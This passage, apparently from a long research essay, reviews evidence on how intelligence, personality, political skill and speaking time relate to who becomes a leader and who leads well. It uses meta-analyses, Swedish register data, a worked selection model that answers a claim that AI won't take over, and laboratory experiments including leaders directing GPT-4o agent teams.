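Conscientiousness loses almost all of its advantage over intelligence when the outcome is a leader's effectiveness. Extraversion keeps an advantage there, but is unrelated to group performance. Extraverts may be better at gaining recognition as leaders than at improving how their groups perform. However, the group performance figures in the last column are based on very little data: three studies with a combined sample of 135 for extraversion, and six with a combined sample of 291 for intelligence. *Great man or great myth*, another quantitative review of leaders' traits, also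 found that the results depend on how researchers measure the trait and the outcome, and on the leader's rank and the type of organisation.

DeRue and his co-authors estimated how much each trait contributes when all are considered together, using a method that divides the explained variance among overlapping predictors. Traits alone explained 22% of the variance in leaders' effectiveness. Extraversion accounted for 35% of that 22%, conscientiousness for 27%, and intelligence for 8%, or less than two percentage points of the total variance. When they added behaviours such as organising the work, listening to staff and rewarding good results, the model explained 58% of the variance, and intelligence's share of the explained variance fell to 1.2%.

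These shares probably understate the role of intelligence. For the correlations between personality traits and effectiveness, DeRue and his co-authors used figures identical to the 2002 averages for leadership in general. The lower figures for effectiveness alone, which they quote in their introduction, would have been a better match for the .15 they used for intelligence. This choice favours extraversion and conscientiousness.

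In the model, leaders' behaviour accounted for nearly all of the relation between intelligence and effectiveness, so the drop to 1.2% also does not mean that intelligence is irrelevant. Passivity accounted for the largest part, since more intelligent leaders were less likely to avoid decisions and leave problems alone.

Among the behaviours, passivity also accounted for the largest share of the explained variance in effectiveness, at 20%. DeRue and colleagues infer that even leading imperfectly is better than doing nothing. This is weak evidence for the importance of agency because, in most such studies, the staff who describe a leader's behaviour also judge the leader, and people who think badly of their boss may remember the boss as absent. Traits and behaviours together explained 92% of the variance in followers' satisfaction with their leader, which is high enough to suggest that some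 of the questionnaires measure the same opinion twice.

### Leaders who are too clever for their group

An average correlation describes a straight-line relationship, in which each extra IQ point helps as much as the one before. In 1985, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed that the relationship is curved, and that leaders can be too intelligent for the people they lead. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) explains and tests his theory.

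Simonton starts from the idea that people accept guidance from someone who solves problems better than they do. If nothing else mattered, a higher score would always help, although each step would help less, because fewer people remain to be overtaken. He then adds two limits. People who score more than about one SD below the leader cannot follow the leader's arguments, and people who score above the leader can find fault with them. Let z be the leader's distance from the group's average in SDs, and Φ(z) the share of people in a bell curve who score below that point. The leader's potential influence is then the share who are persuaded minus the share who may object:

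[Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1)] − [1 − Φ(z)]

For a leader of average intelligence, 34% of the group score lower but can still follow, and 50% score higher. Subtracting the second share from the first gives −16 percentage points. For a leader two SDs above average, hardly anyone scores higher, but only 14% are close enough to follow, which gives 11 points. Setting the slope of the formula to zero puts the peak, about 19 points, at z = ½ + ln 2, or about 1.2 SDs (18 IQ points) above the group's average. The ideal IQ therefore depends on the group, and is higher in a parliament than in a youth gang. If the group needs good relations more than problem-solving, the peak moves down to about half an SD above the average.

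The second limit applies only if the leader cannot or will not simplify. Simonton assumes that leaders who simplify will seem condescending to some listeners and unsophisticated to others. If a clever leader can explain a plan plainly without putting anyone off, the leader is no longer hard to follow and a higher score always helps. The theory therefore describes intelligent people who lack this social skill.

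To test the theory, Antonakis and colleagues recruited 379 middle managers, most of them from seven multinational companies. Nearly eight people on average rated each manager, including subordinates, peers and the manager's boss. The personnel departments supplied the raters' names, so managers could not choose their own raters. For 171 of the managers, the researchers also had results from the Wonderlic, a 12-minute test of general intelligence. These managers' average score was equivalent to an IQ of about 111. The researchers estimated that the managers' subordinates averaged about 106, so the theory predicted a peak at an IQ of 124.

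The ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell. This curve appeared for eight of ten leadership styles that people associate with effective leaders, after controlling for the managers' personality, age, gender, company and country. The theory had predicted a peak at 124, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The theory had also predicted that very high and very low scorers would more often show ineffective styles, such as avoiding decisions, but there was no sign of that.

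The prediction of 124 also assumes that the IQs of a manager's staff vary as much as those of the whole population. People who do similar work for the same firm probably vary less. If their SD is 10 points instead of 15, and they can still follow someone up to 15 points above them, the same calculation puts the peak only about 12 points above their average, at 118.

The evidence for the rise is much stronger than the evidence for the fall. If the scores followed a bell curve, only about 40 of the 171 managers were above the peak, and only about ten had an IQ above 130. The researchers also fitted a parabola, which has to fall after its peak, so it could show a decline even if the ratings in fact levelled off at an IQ of 120. A larger sample of very high scorers would be needed to distinguish a decline from a plateau.

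The outcome was also perceived leadership. The researchers warn that highly intelligent managers may be effective even if the people around them do not see it, and that their results do not show that high intelligence is unimportant. They give American presidents as an example. Historians' ratings of 41 presidents correlate .55 with estimates of the presidents' intelligence, yet the brightest presidents won office by the narrowest margins. No president took a test for this purpose, so the estimates may be too high for presidents whom scholars admire. In the Swedish registers, chief executives' pay kept rising with test scores even near the top of the scale. A penalty for high intelligence may therefore apply mainly where people need the approval of those they lead.

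### Political skill

Political skill is the closest thing to strategic skill that psychologists have measured in many workplaces. Gerald Ferris and colleagues developed a questionnaire that covers how well people read others, influence them, build networks and appear sincere. *Political Skill and Work Outcomes* (Munyon, Summers and colleagues, 2015), which Ferris co-wrote, combined the results of many studies and found that people with more political skill tend to have better outcomes at work.

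Political skill is only part of strategic skill, and someone could score high on the questionnaire without knowing anything about procedure. In the purchasing example, it might capture how Tomas won over the finance director's staff, but not that he waited for the annual review or found the clause that forced a vote.

A common objection is that people often rate themselves on the questionnaire. Confident people may overrate their skill, and may also overrate their careers if they describe those themselves, so the two ratings will correlate even if the skill has no effect. This problem is smaller when someone else reports the outcome or when it comes from payroll records. If people misjudge themselves in ways unrelated to their careers, the correlation will be too low.

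Ratings by colleagues create a different problem, because politically skilled people are good at impressing others and may be rated highly for that rather than for better work. This hardly matters in a study of reputation, which consists of other people's opinions and can lead to a promotion, but it matters a great deal in a study of influence. If Tomas's colleagues call him highly effective but the purchasing rule stays in force, he has impressed them without changing what the firm does.

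*Career success implications of political skill* found that, among 191 employees in a wide range of occupations, political skill was related to four of five career outcomes, and the ability to build networks was the most important of its four parts. Networks may help people hear about openings and find allies, but a promotion also brings new contacts, so success may partly explain the network. *Integrating Personality and Social Networks* (2015), a meta-analysis, found that being someone many colleagues turn to was more closely related to career success than being a link between people who do not know each other. Personality still predicted success among people with equally good network positions, so contacts do not fully explain why some personalities do better.

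To compare political skill with intelligence, it is important to know whether political skill predicts anything that test scores and personality do not. Its overlap with extraversion could account for much of its apparent effect. Suppose that political skill and extraversion each correlate .30 with career success and .50 with each other. Political skill alone would explain 9% of the variance in career success, but it would add only 3 percentage points to what extraversion explains. Banister and Meriac (2015), in *Political Skill and Work Attitudes*, say that whether political skill is distinct from related measures is an important open question. A convincing test would have colleagues rate political skill, take later promotions from company records, and control for both test scores and personality.

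Almost all of this research is about employees. Blickle, Frieder and Ferris (2018) think that politicians would benefit from political skill, but note that nobody had yet studied it in politicians. Some related evidence comes from Britain, where a party had members of parliament and volunteers assess would-be candidates in exercises based on an MP's work. Silvester and Wyatt (2018) report in *Political Effectiveness* that critical thinking and communication skill predicted both the candidates' share of the vote in the 2005 general election and how much that share had changed. Votes are a better measure of success than colleagues' opinions, and the change in vote share partly accounts for some seats being safer than others. Since critical thinking is close to what intelligence tests measure, the result does not favour social skill over intelligence.

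### Practical intelligence

The psychologist Robert Sternberg studied the same kind of ability as part of practical intelligence, the ability to deal with everyday and working life. He argued that it is largely separate from the academic intelligence that IQ tests measure. His tests describe a situation at work and several possible responses, and score people by how closely their judgements match those of experienced or successful people in the field. This avoids the weakness of self-ratings, because people have to show what they know. But the scoring rewards conventional answers, so it might give a low score to someone who has found an unusual way to get a decision changed.

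Linda Gottfredson, a psychologist who studies intelligence, objected that Sternberg's evidence was too weak to establish a second general ability comparable to g. Much of it came from small studies of narrow groups, such as managers or students at selective universities, where range restriction alone could explain a low correlation with IQ. She also saw his tests as measures of job-specific knowledge. People gain such knowledge with experience, and those with higher general intelligence tend to gain it faster.

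## What the average test scores of leaders can and cannot show

Swedish mayors, members of parliament and heads of large firms scored above average on the army's test, but most scored far below the top. People often conclude from facts like these that intelligence matters little for gaining power. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman make an argument of this kind in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. They think AI systems' main advantage would be processing large amounts of information quickly, a skill that IQ roughly measures in humans. If that skill were key to leading companies or countries, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about 3 standard deviations (SD) above the mean. They cite Swedish averages that are far lower, about 0.85 SD above the mean for heads of firms with 250 or more employees and 0.7 SD for members of parliament.

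These averages describe people who already lead. To find out how much intelligence helps someone become a leader, we need to compare the chances of people with different scores, which can give a very different impression. *Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2015) gives the average height in the NBA, the top American basketball league, as about 6 feet 7 inches (2.01 metres). Many thousands of American men are taller than that and do not play in the NBA, even though height is important in basketball.

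### An illustration with invented leaders

Suppose that everyone has a score for intelligence and a score for influence, and that the two are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and the relation between them is a straight line with even scatter) and correlate at .27, the corrected average from the studies of leadership. "Leaders" here are the top 0.1% in influence. This is an illustration rather than an estimate, because nobody has measured influence across a whole population, and most of those studies looked at ordinary workplaces and groups.

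A leader needs an influence score of at least t = 3.09 SD, the point that only 0.1% of a bell curve exceeds. The average influence of everyone above that point is φ(t)/p, where φ(t) is the height of the bell curve at t and p is the share of people above it. That is .00337 / .001, or 3.37 SD. With a correlation of .27, people who are one SD higher in influence are on average .27 SD higher in intelligence, so the leaders' mean intelligence is

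r · φ(t)/p = .27 × 3.37 = 0.91 SD

This corresponds to an IQ of about 114, the same as that of the median chief executive of a large Swedish firm.

The chance that a person with intelligence x becomes a leader needs a second formula. People with that score have an average influence of r·x, and they vary around it with an SD of √(1 − r²), which is 0.963 here. The share of them above the threshold is

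1 − Φ((t − r·x) / √(1 − r²))

where Φ is again the share of a bell curve below a given point. For someone of average intelligence, x is 0, the expression in the brackets is 3.09 / 0.963 = 3.21, and the chance is 0.067%, or 1 in 1,500. For someone at +3 SD, an IQ of 145, it is (3.09 − 0.81) / 0.963 = 2.37, and the chance is 0.89%, or 1 in 112. The second person is about 13 times as likely to become a leader, even though the average leader has an IQ of only 114.

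The result depends heavily on the correlation:

| Correlation | Leaders' mean intelligence | Equivalent IQ | Chance of leading at average intelligence | Chance at +3 SD | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .10 | +0.34 SD | 105 | 1 in 1,050 | 1 in 400 | 2.7 |
| .27 | +0.91 SD | 114 | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 112 | 13 |
| .50 | +1.68 SD | 125 | 1 in 5,600 | 1 in 30 | 185 |

How much a high score raises the chance of being a leader also depends on how exclusive the group is. If "leaders" meant the top tenth in influence, a correlation of .27 would make someone who scored three standard deviations above the mean only about 3.4 times as likely to be a leader as someone with an average score.

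For leaders to average +3 SD, as Barak and Edelman expect, the correlation would have to be 3 / 3.37 = .89, and intelligence would have to explain 79% of the variance in influence. The Swedish averages are good evidence against a relation that strong, but they don't show that intelligence hardly matters, because even a correlation of .50, which is high for research on people, would leave the average leader far below +3 SD.

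### Swedish chief executives compared with the illustration

In Adams and colleagues' data, 4.2% of Swedish men were in the top stanine of the cognitive test, compared with 16.9% of the chief executives of large firms. The middle stanine held 22.3% of men and 7.4% of these executives. A man in the top stanine was therefore about 12 times as likely to run a large firm as a man in the middle one. This ratio is based on only about 25 executives in the top stanine and 11 in the middle one, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 25. Even a ratio of 6 would be a large advantage, although five out of six of these executives were outside the top stanine.

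The first formula can also be used to estimate the correlation from the executives' average score. The 148 executives were about 1 in 8,600 of the men in the data. If a single normally distributed quality decided who got these posts, they would average 3.92 SD above the mean on it. They averaged 1.04 SD above the mean on the cognitive test, and dividing 1.04 by 3.92 gives a correlation of .27 between test scores and that quality. The match with the leadership studies is partly luck, since those studies measured something else, but it suggests that .27 is a reasonable value to use for large-firm executives.

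The same calculation partly supports Barak and Edelman. Doctors made up about 1 in 135 of the men, a much less exclusive group than the executives, yet they averaged 1.21 SD on the cognitive test, which implies a correlation of about .44. Test scores were therefore more strongly related to becoming a doctor than to becoming the head of a large company. Barak and Edelman cite this kind of difference to argue that better information processing brings diminishing returns in jobs with long-term goals, where events become too unpredictable for even a very good analyst. But medical schools select heavily on grades, which would produce the same pattern even if intelligence were equally useful in both jobs.

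### Why so few leaders have very high scores

High scorers are rare among leaders partly because they are rare everywhere. In the illustration, a population of a million contains 1,000 leaders and about 1,350 people with an IQ above 145, but only about 15 people are in both groups. About 383,000 people are within half an SD of average intelligence, and about 260 of them are leaders. Leaders from this middle group therefore outnumber leaders with an IQ above 145 by about 17 to 1, even though a person with an IQ above 145 is far more likely to become a leader.

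Lewis explains this with a simplified model in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and the two are unrelated. Suppose ten people score above +4 SD in intelligence. They will probably be close to average in conscientiousness, and since only about 2% of people are above +2 SD on any trait, it is unlikely that any of the ten are that conscientious. About 430 people will score above +3 SD in intelligence, and about ten of those will also be above +2 SD in conscientiousness. These ten will usually be richer than the most intelligent people, because 3 + 2 is more than 4 + 0.

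In this model, more intelligence always helps, yet the richest people are still not the most intelligent. The shortage of exceptional scores among leaders is therefore no evidence for Simonton's theory that leaders can be too clever for their group, though the theory may still be right.

When there are few posts and the correlation is well below 1, most of the people who are as able as the leaders will not get one. Their large number is therefore also weaker evidence against the importance of intelligence than it seems. Sweden had more than 100 equally able men in corporate management for every chief executive of a large firm. In the illustration, about 180 people per leader are at least as intelligent as the average leader, and with a correlation of .50 there would still be 46.

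### Traits that look opposed among leaders

Studying only leaders can also make two unrelated traits appear negatively correlated, because people weak in one trait usually needed to be strong in the other to reach the top. Cook (2017), in *Negative correlation introduced by success*, gives the example of film actors. If success takes a combination of beauty and acting ability, the most beautiful of the successful actors will tend to be the worse performers, even if the two traits are unrelated in the general population. Cook also simulated two independent traits, each distributed like IQ, and found that the correlation among those who succeeded became more negative as he raised the total score needed for success.

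Statisticians know this effect as Berkson's paradox. Downey's *Berkson Goes to College* applies it to an imaginary elite university where students average 700 on both a verbal and a mathematics test. A student who scored 750 on the verbal test probably scored below 700 in mathematics, because admission depends partly on both scores. *Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics* describes the same effect at a university that admits people for academic ability, sporting ability or both. In *Collider scope*, Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) warn that researchers often expect unrepresentative samples to distort only averages, when they can also distort the associations between traits.

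Selected samples have also complicated research on intelligence and conscientiousness. Some studies find that more intelligent people are less conscientious. One explanation, compensation theory, is that less intelligent but ambitious people learn to be more organised and persistent. According to *Intelligence, Personality and Tolerance of Ambiguity*, other researchers have shown that the true correlation may be zero or positive, and that selected samples can make it look negative. *Is There Evidence for Intelligence-by-Conscientiousness Interaction in the Prediction of Change* reports a similar argument about students, that the negative relation disappears in samples not selected for academic achievement.

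The same mistake is easy to make about powerful people. People who lack both intelligence and determination rarely become prime minister, so a comparison of prime ministers leaves most of them out. A biographer who compares forty prime ministers might therefore notice that the most determined were not the cleverest, and wrongly conclude that intelligence gets in the way of determination.

How large this effect is depends on how closely the traits determine success. For two traits that are unrelated in the population and each correlate at r with influence, the correlation among leaders is

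−r²δ / (1 − r²δ)

where δ is the share of the variance in influence that selection removes, about .93 for the top 0.1%. If the two traits fully determined influence and counted equally, r² would be .5 and the correlation among leaders would be −.87. With r at .50 it is −.30, and with r at .27 it is only −.07. So if intelligence and agency each had about the relation with influence that studies of leadership suggest for intelligence, selection would produce a barely visible trade-off. A strong negative correlation among real leaders would need some other explanation, unless both traits mattered much more than these studies indicate.

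### Limits of the calculation

The factor of 13 compares the chances of becoming a leader for people who differ in intelligence, and it would be the same even if intelligence had no effect on those chances. For example, if a privileged childhood raised both test scores and influence, and correlated at .52 with each, that alone would produce a correlation of .52 × .52 = .27 between them. The Swedish comparison of brothers makes such an extreme case unlikely, at least for politicians, but other causes may still explain part of the correlation. If they explained half of it, raising an average person's intelligence by 3 SD would make that person about four times as likely to become a leader, instead of 13 times.

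The calculation also works for any trait, so it can be used to argue for agency or strategic skill too, and cannot show that intelligence matters more than either. Extraversion, for example, had an average correlation of .31 with leadership. With that correlation, the formula implies that a person at +3 SD in extraversion is about 20 times as likely to lead as an average person.

Most of what decides who leads also remains unexplained. Even the person at +3 SD has a less than 1% chance of becoming a leader. Heads of large Swedish firms earned about 12 times as much as other men in the population, and still earned almost ten times as much after Adams and her co-authors adjusted for cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability and height. About a quarter of the men with a better combination of these traits than the median large-firm chief executive worked in occupations that Statistics Sweden classes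 as low- or medium-skill.

Career choice can bias the correlation in either direction. About another quarter of these men worked in IT, engineering, teaching or medicine, and many of them may never have wanted to run a company. If high scorers often prefer these fields, the correlation understates how much intelligence would help someone who tried to gain power. It could also overstate that benefit if bright people are more likely to seek senior posts because teachers and parents encourage them to.

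Finally, the formula assumes that each extra point of intelligence raises average influence by the same amount, however high the score. The Swedish data on executives' pay are hardly enough to check this at the extremes, because even the highest-scoring group covers about 1% of men. There are no observations beyond the human range, where the argument about AI systems would need the assumption to hold. The formula gives someone at +10 SD, an IQ of 250, about a one in three chance of becoming a leader, but no test can measure such an IQ and no known person has had one.

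## Experiments on negotiation, group leadership and initiative

The calculation in the previous section gives the same answer whether intelligence causes influence or merely accompanies it. Experiments provide better evidence about causes because the researcher decides who works with whom, what they have to achieve and how to score the result. If a manager's teams keep doing well when their members are assigned at random, the manager is probably the reason. But researchers cannot assign intelligence at random, so the relation between participants' test scores and their results remains a correlation even in an experiment. Agency is easier to change. In a trial in Togo, researchers trained randomly chosen business owners to take the initiative and then tracked their profits.

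### Negotiation

In a typical laboratory negotiation, two people receive roles and private instructions. For example, one plays a recruiter and the other a job candidate, and they have to agree on a salary, a starting date and the length of the holidays. The instructions assign points to every possible term, so researchers can score the deal for each side.

Some terms only divide points between the two. An extra 1,000 euros of salary might give the candidate 10 points and take 10 from the recruiter. Other terms allow both to gain. Suppose that a long holiday gives the candidate 40 points and takes only 10 from the recruiter, while an early start gives the recruiter 40 and takes 10 from the candidate. If they meet halfway on both terms, each ends up with 15 points. If the candidate accepts the early start in return for the whole holiday, each gets 30. Researchers call the combined points of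 both sides "value created" and each side's share "value claimed".

Most researchers long believed that a negotiator's personal traits made little difference. Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein (2013), in *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence*, trace this belief to an early review based on limited data. Their meta-analysis found that intelligence, emotional intelligence (skill at recognising and understanding emotions) and many personality traits predicted negotiation outcomes. Of the five broad personality traits, only conscientiousness predicted none of the outcomes, although it is among the better predictors of leadership.

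Some of the relations were stronger in field data than in the laboratory. Ability may matter more in real negotiations because people can prepare for weeks. But able people may also have more experience or a better job to fall back on, and those advantages would look like an effect of ability.

Many traits can each predict negotiation results a little. Elfenbein (2021), in *Individual differences in negotiation*, describes the findings as relatively weak and argues that theories have to take both parties into account. A stubborn seller may get an excellent price from a timid buyer but no deal from a stubborn one, so the seller's traits alone explain little. According to the Program on Negotiation's *In Negotiation, How Much Do Personality and Other Individual Differences Matter?*, Elfenbein and colleagues separated the effect of the person from that of the pairing by having nearly 150 business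 students negotiate with every other member of a group of four or five, in a different simulation each time. If a student claims a lot from four different opponents, the result is probably not just due to a weak opponent.

Not every experiment finds that intelligence matters. *Sense and sensibility*, a study of negotiations between employees and recruiters, found that general mental ability was unrelated to the results. Pairs earned more together when one negotiator was good at recognising emotions, but the gain went to the other negotiator. In *Reading your counterpart*, Elfenbein, Foo and colleagues studied participants from Singapore in the role of seller. Those who recognised facial expressions well also created more value, but they took a larger share for themselves too. Skill at recognising emotions may therefore improve a deal without benefiting the negotiator who has it.

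The instructions in such experiments usually also fix what each side gets if the talks fail. In negotiations outside the laboratory, this alternative can easily matter more than any trait. In an invented example, a seller will accept any price above 8,000 euros for a van and a buyer will pay up to 10,000. Prices in such sales average 9,000 euros with an SD of 300, and they correlate .20 with the seller's intelligence, so a seller who is one SD more intelligent gets 60 euros more on average. If another buyer has already offered 9,500 euros, the price has to fall between 9,500 and 10,000, and splitting that gap evenly gives 9,750. That is 750 euros above the average, as much as 12.5 SD of intelligence would add, and people differ by a few SD at most. Even a poor bargainer with the rival offer will do better than the average seller without it. A rival offer of 8,100 euros would raise the even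 split by only 50 euros, but a good alternative can remove most of the room for bargaining.

Some people have a good outside option through wealth or luck, and others create one. Finding a second buyer before talks begin, for example, takes agency and some strategic skill. An experiment that gives participants an outside option in the instructions measures only how well they bargain, not their ability to create that option.

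### Anticipating opponents

Strategic skill includes foreseeing what other people will do, which economists study with a guessing game. Every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average, such as 70%, wins. A player who expects the others to choose at random expects an average of about 50 and picks 35. A player who thinks the others have reasoned this far picks 70% of 35, or 24.5, and one more step leads to about 17. Economists call the number of steps a player's level. Endless steps lead to 0, which is the game's equilibrium because nobody gains by switching if everyone picks 0.

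Zero is a poor choice against people who stop reasoning early, though. If the others pick numbers around 35, the winning number is near 24.5. Players therefore need to judge how far their opponents will reason, and then go one step further.

Gill and Prowse (2016), in *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, had people play this game repeatedly. Players with higher cognitive ability chose numbers closer to the equilibrium, settled on it more often and earned more. Gill and Prowse estimated from the choices that abler players reasoned at higher levels, and at higher levels still when their opponents were abler. In a 2014 version of the paper, they reported that less able players did not adjust to their opponents. Agreeable and emotionally stable players also did better and learned faster, but cognitive ability had a stronger effect on behaviour.

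The experiment is good evidence that intelligence contributes to strategic skill, but the game tests only a narrow part of that skill. The players know the rules, who their opponents are and what counts as winning, and they can learn between rounds. Someone trying to stop a motorway from being built has to find out who decides and by what procedure, and may get only one attempt.

### Who becomes the leader

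When a group has no appointed leader, its members tend to accept the person who talks most as leader. According to what psychologists call the babble hypothesis, the amount a person talks matters more than the quality of what they say. A correlation between talking and leading does not alone establish this, because intelligent or outgoing people may both talk more and lead better, and a group may give more speaking time to someone it already treats as its leader.

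*Testing the babble hypothesis* (2020), by Neil MacLaren and colleagues, reports a study of students who worked on a task in small groups. Speaking time had a direct effect on who emerged as leader, even after the researchers accounted for intelligence, personality, gender and the possible influence of leadership on speaking time. This conclusion depends on statistical adjustment, since nobody told the students how much to talk. Men received about one vote more than women on average, according to the World Economic Forum's *People who speak more are more likely to be considered leaders* (2021). *Signaling with babble?*, a later study with a different group task, suggests that such a gap may come partly from how listeners interpret men's and women's speech, not just from how much they talk.

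MacLaren (2021) points out in *Speaking Time and Leadership* that the people who emerge as leaders are not necessarily the most qualified. He writes that decades of research have found that speaking time predicts who will seem a leader better than intelligence or knowledge of the subject does.

Groups may follow talkative people because they mistake them for competent ones. The psychologists Cameron Anderson and Gavin Kilduff examined this in two 2009 studies, summarised by PsyBlog, of how group members see a dominant colleague. In one, both team members and outside judges thought the most outspoken people were more intelligent. In the other, groups solved mathematical problems, so the researchers could compare impressions with ability. The people who spoke up most got the highest ratings for leadership and mathematics, even when their scores on the SAT, an American university admission test,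 did not support those ratings in mathematics. Management Issues' *Survival of the loudest* reports that the most dominant quarter gave answers 63% of the time and the least dominant quarter 36%. Anderson said the dominant people were very confident but no more competent than the others.

These results may explain why, in the leadership studies, ratings of perceived intelligence predicted leadership better than test scores did. Offering an answer unprompted is a small act of agency, and a group may mistake this for intelligence. Anderson and Kilduff's groups made this mistake with mathematical problems, which have right and wrong answers. The mistake is probably harder to notice in a policy debate, where years may pass before anyone knows whose advice was good.

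A person can seem like a leader without changing what the group does. Cheng et al. (2013) measured both perceived and actual influence among strangers who completed a group task and then judged one another. The study compared two ways of gaining status: dominance, which relies on intimidation, and prestige, which comes from skills that others respect. Both increased perceived influence and actual influence, which was measured from behaviour. Group members liked the people with prestige but not the dominant ones.

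Dominance and prestige may differ more over time. Darwinian Business' *The rise and fall of the dominant leader* (2019) describes a later study that followed groups of students for a semester. Dominance helped students gain status when the groups were new, but this stopped within weeks, while prestige kept raising their status. Experiments that last an hour may therefore overstate how far forceful people get among colleagues who know them. But organisations may give a forceful newcomer a formal post in those early weeks, and the post's authority will not fade in the same way.

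### Who leads well

To separate skill at leading from skill at becoming the leader, researchers have to choose the leaders themselves. Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?*, with 555 people at a University of Essex laboratory. Each of 186 managers led four different teams in turn, each with two randomly assigned workers.

The teams had eight minutes, including short breaks to regroup, to solve numerical, spatial and analytical problems. The manager decided who worked on which type of problem, could change this at any time, and solved problems too. A team's score was its lowest score on any of the three types, so a team whose lowest score was 2 for spatial problems scored 2, even if it had 12 points for numerical ones. The manager's screen showed the team score but not which type was lowest, so the manager had to ask. Workers earned the same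 whatever the result, so the manager had to motivate them by means other than pay.

All participants had first solved similar problems alone. The researchers used these results to predict each team's score:

G = γ₁M + γ₂W + ε

Here G is the team's score, M is the manager's own skill at the problems, W is the workers' skill, and the γs are weights estimated from the data. The remainder, ε, is how far the team scored above or below the prediction. A manager's contribution is the average of ε over the four teams, so managers get no credit simply for solving problems quickly.

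A manager one SD better than average on this measure raised the team's score by 0.22 SD, an effect that large would occur by chance alone only about 3% of the time. Including the managers' own problem-solving raises the effect to 0.28 SD. Workers who were one SD more skilled raised the score by a similar amount, 0.27 SD.

In about half of the sessions, a lottery picked the managers. In the others, the job went to the people who rated their desire for it highest on a scale from 1 to 10. The table shows how several traits correlated with the managers' contributions.

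| Trait | Managers picked by lottery | Managers who wanted the job |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | .22 | .29 |
| Economic decision-making | .23 | .10 |
| Recognising emotions | −.02 | .19 |
| Political skill | −.04 | −.24 |
| Extraversion | −.07 | −.23 |
| Conscientiousness | .00 | −.02 |

Among the lottery managers, fluid intelligence and economic decision-making were the only measures with a statistically significant relation to performance. These managers are better evidence of what makes a good manager, because the other group contains only people who were keen to lead. The researchers tested fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, with Raven's matrices, and measured economic decision-making with a computer game in which players assign workers to tasks.

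The correlation of .22 for intelligence is uncertain because it comes from only 90 managers. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from .01 to .41, and the one for political skill anywhere from −.25 to .17. The .22 is also likely to be too low, since four short rounds give a poor estimate of a manager's ability. The manager accounted for only about 5% of the variance in a single team's score. If the other 95% is unrelated to the manager, correcting for this noise would raise the correlation for intelligence to roughly .5. The correction is crude, but it shows that intelligence may matter much more for managing such a team than .22 suggests.

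The comparison with personality and political skill favours intelligence, because the researchers tested how well participants reasoned but asked them to describe their own personality and political skill. The personality questionnaire had ten questions for all five traits, and the political skill questionnaire left out networking, which had no use in the laboratory. Besides reasoning well, good managers kept track of which type of problem was holding the team back, kept the workers motivated and gave them tasks that suited them. Monitoring and motivation mattered more than assigning suitable tasks.

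The people who most wanted to manage were more extraverted and more willing to take risks, and men wanted the job somewhat more than women. Teams whose managers had wanted the job scored 0.13 SD lower than teams whose managers were chosen by lottery, or about 0.10 SD lower when the researchers controlled for differences between the teams. In the abstract of the version published in 2026, Weidmann and colleagues state flatly that managers who want the job perform worse, but the evidence is weaker than that because the 0.13 SD difference is not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = .09). The researchers also assigned whole sessions, 39 in all, to one method of choosing managers or the other, but calculated the uncertainty as if each team were independent. Teams in the same session shared managers and workers, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. It is safer to conclude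 that wanting the job did not make people much better at it.

Overconfidence may be part of the reason. People who were keen to manage overestimated how well they had done compared with others. Among the managers who had wanted the job, those who rated their own social skills highest tended to do worse on a test of recognising emotions.

The Finnish council elections seem to conflict with the laboratory result, because municipal finances improved after councils gained men who liked to take charge. But those men had put themselves forward, campaigned and won over voters, any of which could have filtered out people who only overrated themselves. In the laboratory, people became managers by choosing a high number on a scale when offered the job. That shows a wish to lead, but not the persistence or the habit of acting unprompted that agency also includes.

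Two further studies checked whether the laboratory results carry over to real jobs. Weidmann and colleagues found LinkedIn career histories for 73 of the managers. Those who were one SD better at managing in the laboratory received 0.16 more promotions a year, a large difference given the average of 0.25. One SD of fluid intelligence was associated with 0.13 more promotions a year, and one SD of decision-making with 0.10. But the researchers also counted a move from a low-wage to a high-wage country as a promotion, and such a move may depend more on a visa than on management skill.

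They also tested store managers at a South American retail company. When a manager one SD better than average arrived, a store's sales rose by about 25%, or $4.1 million a year. This estimate is less secure than one from random assignment because headquarters decided who moved where, although sales showed no sign of rising before the moves. Among the 94 managers with usable data, those one SD better at economic decision-making performed 0.19 SD better, while scores on Raven's matrices did not predict performance.

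Store managers have already been selected several times, so range restriction may hide part of the effect of intelligence, but to explain the result it would have to hide much less of the effect of decision-making skill. The decision-making game requires players to divide their attention, handle numbers and work out who is relatively best at each task, which is closer to a manager's daily work than solving pattern puzzles is. The result fits Sternberg's claim that practical ability at work is partly separate from test intelligence, but his critics could reply that a numerical game is still largely a test of reasoning.

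### Leading people and leading AI agents

*Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025) used a task that depends on conversation. A leader and three followers have to solve a problem, such as diagnosing a faulty machine, and each holds clues that the others lack. The followers can talk only to the leader, by text, so the leader has to draw out the clues and combine them. Each of 249 leaders did this with six teams of people and six teams of AI agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

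Leaders who did well with people also did well with AI agents, with a correlation of .67, or .81 after correction for measurement noise. Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems, compared with 10% for those one standard deviation below. Fluid intelligence, economic decision-making and skill at recognising emotions all predicted success. Recognising emotions correlated .45 with results in human teams and .37 in AI teams, but it had made no difference among the managers chosen by lottery in Essex. This may be because leaders need the skill more when they have to draw information out of people than when they assign them problems.

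How much leaders wrote was not reliably related to how well they led. Good leaders asked more questions, had more back-and-forth with their teams and more often wrote "we" and "us". Leaders who used more positive language also did better, but this relation was weaker with AI agents than with people. Overconfident people were again keener to lead, whether the team was human or AI.

Talking a lot therefore seems to help people gain a leading role more than it helps them do the job. However, the two findings come from different tasks. MacLaren's students talked freely and chose their leaders, while the leaders in the other study had the role from the start and were the only people their followers could write to. Someone who must compete for attention may need to talk more before they can ask good questions.

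### Training people to take the initiative

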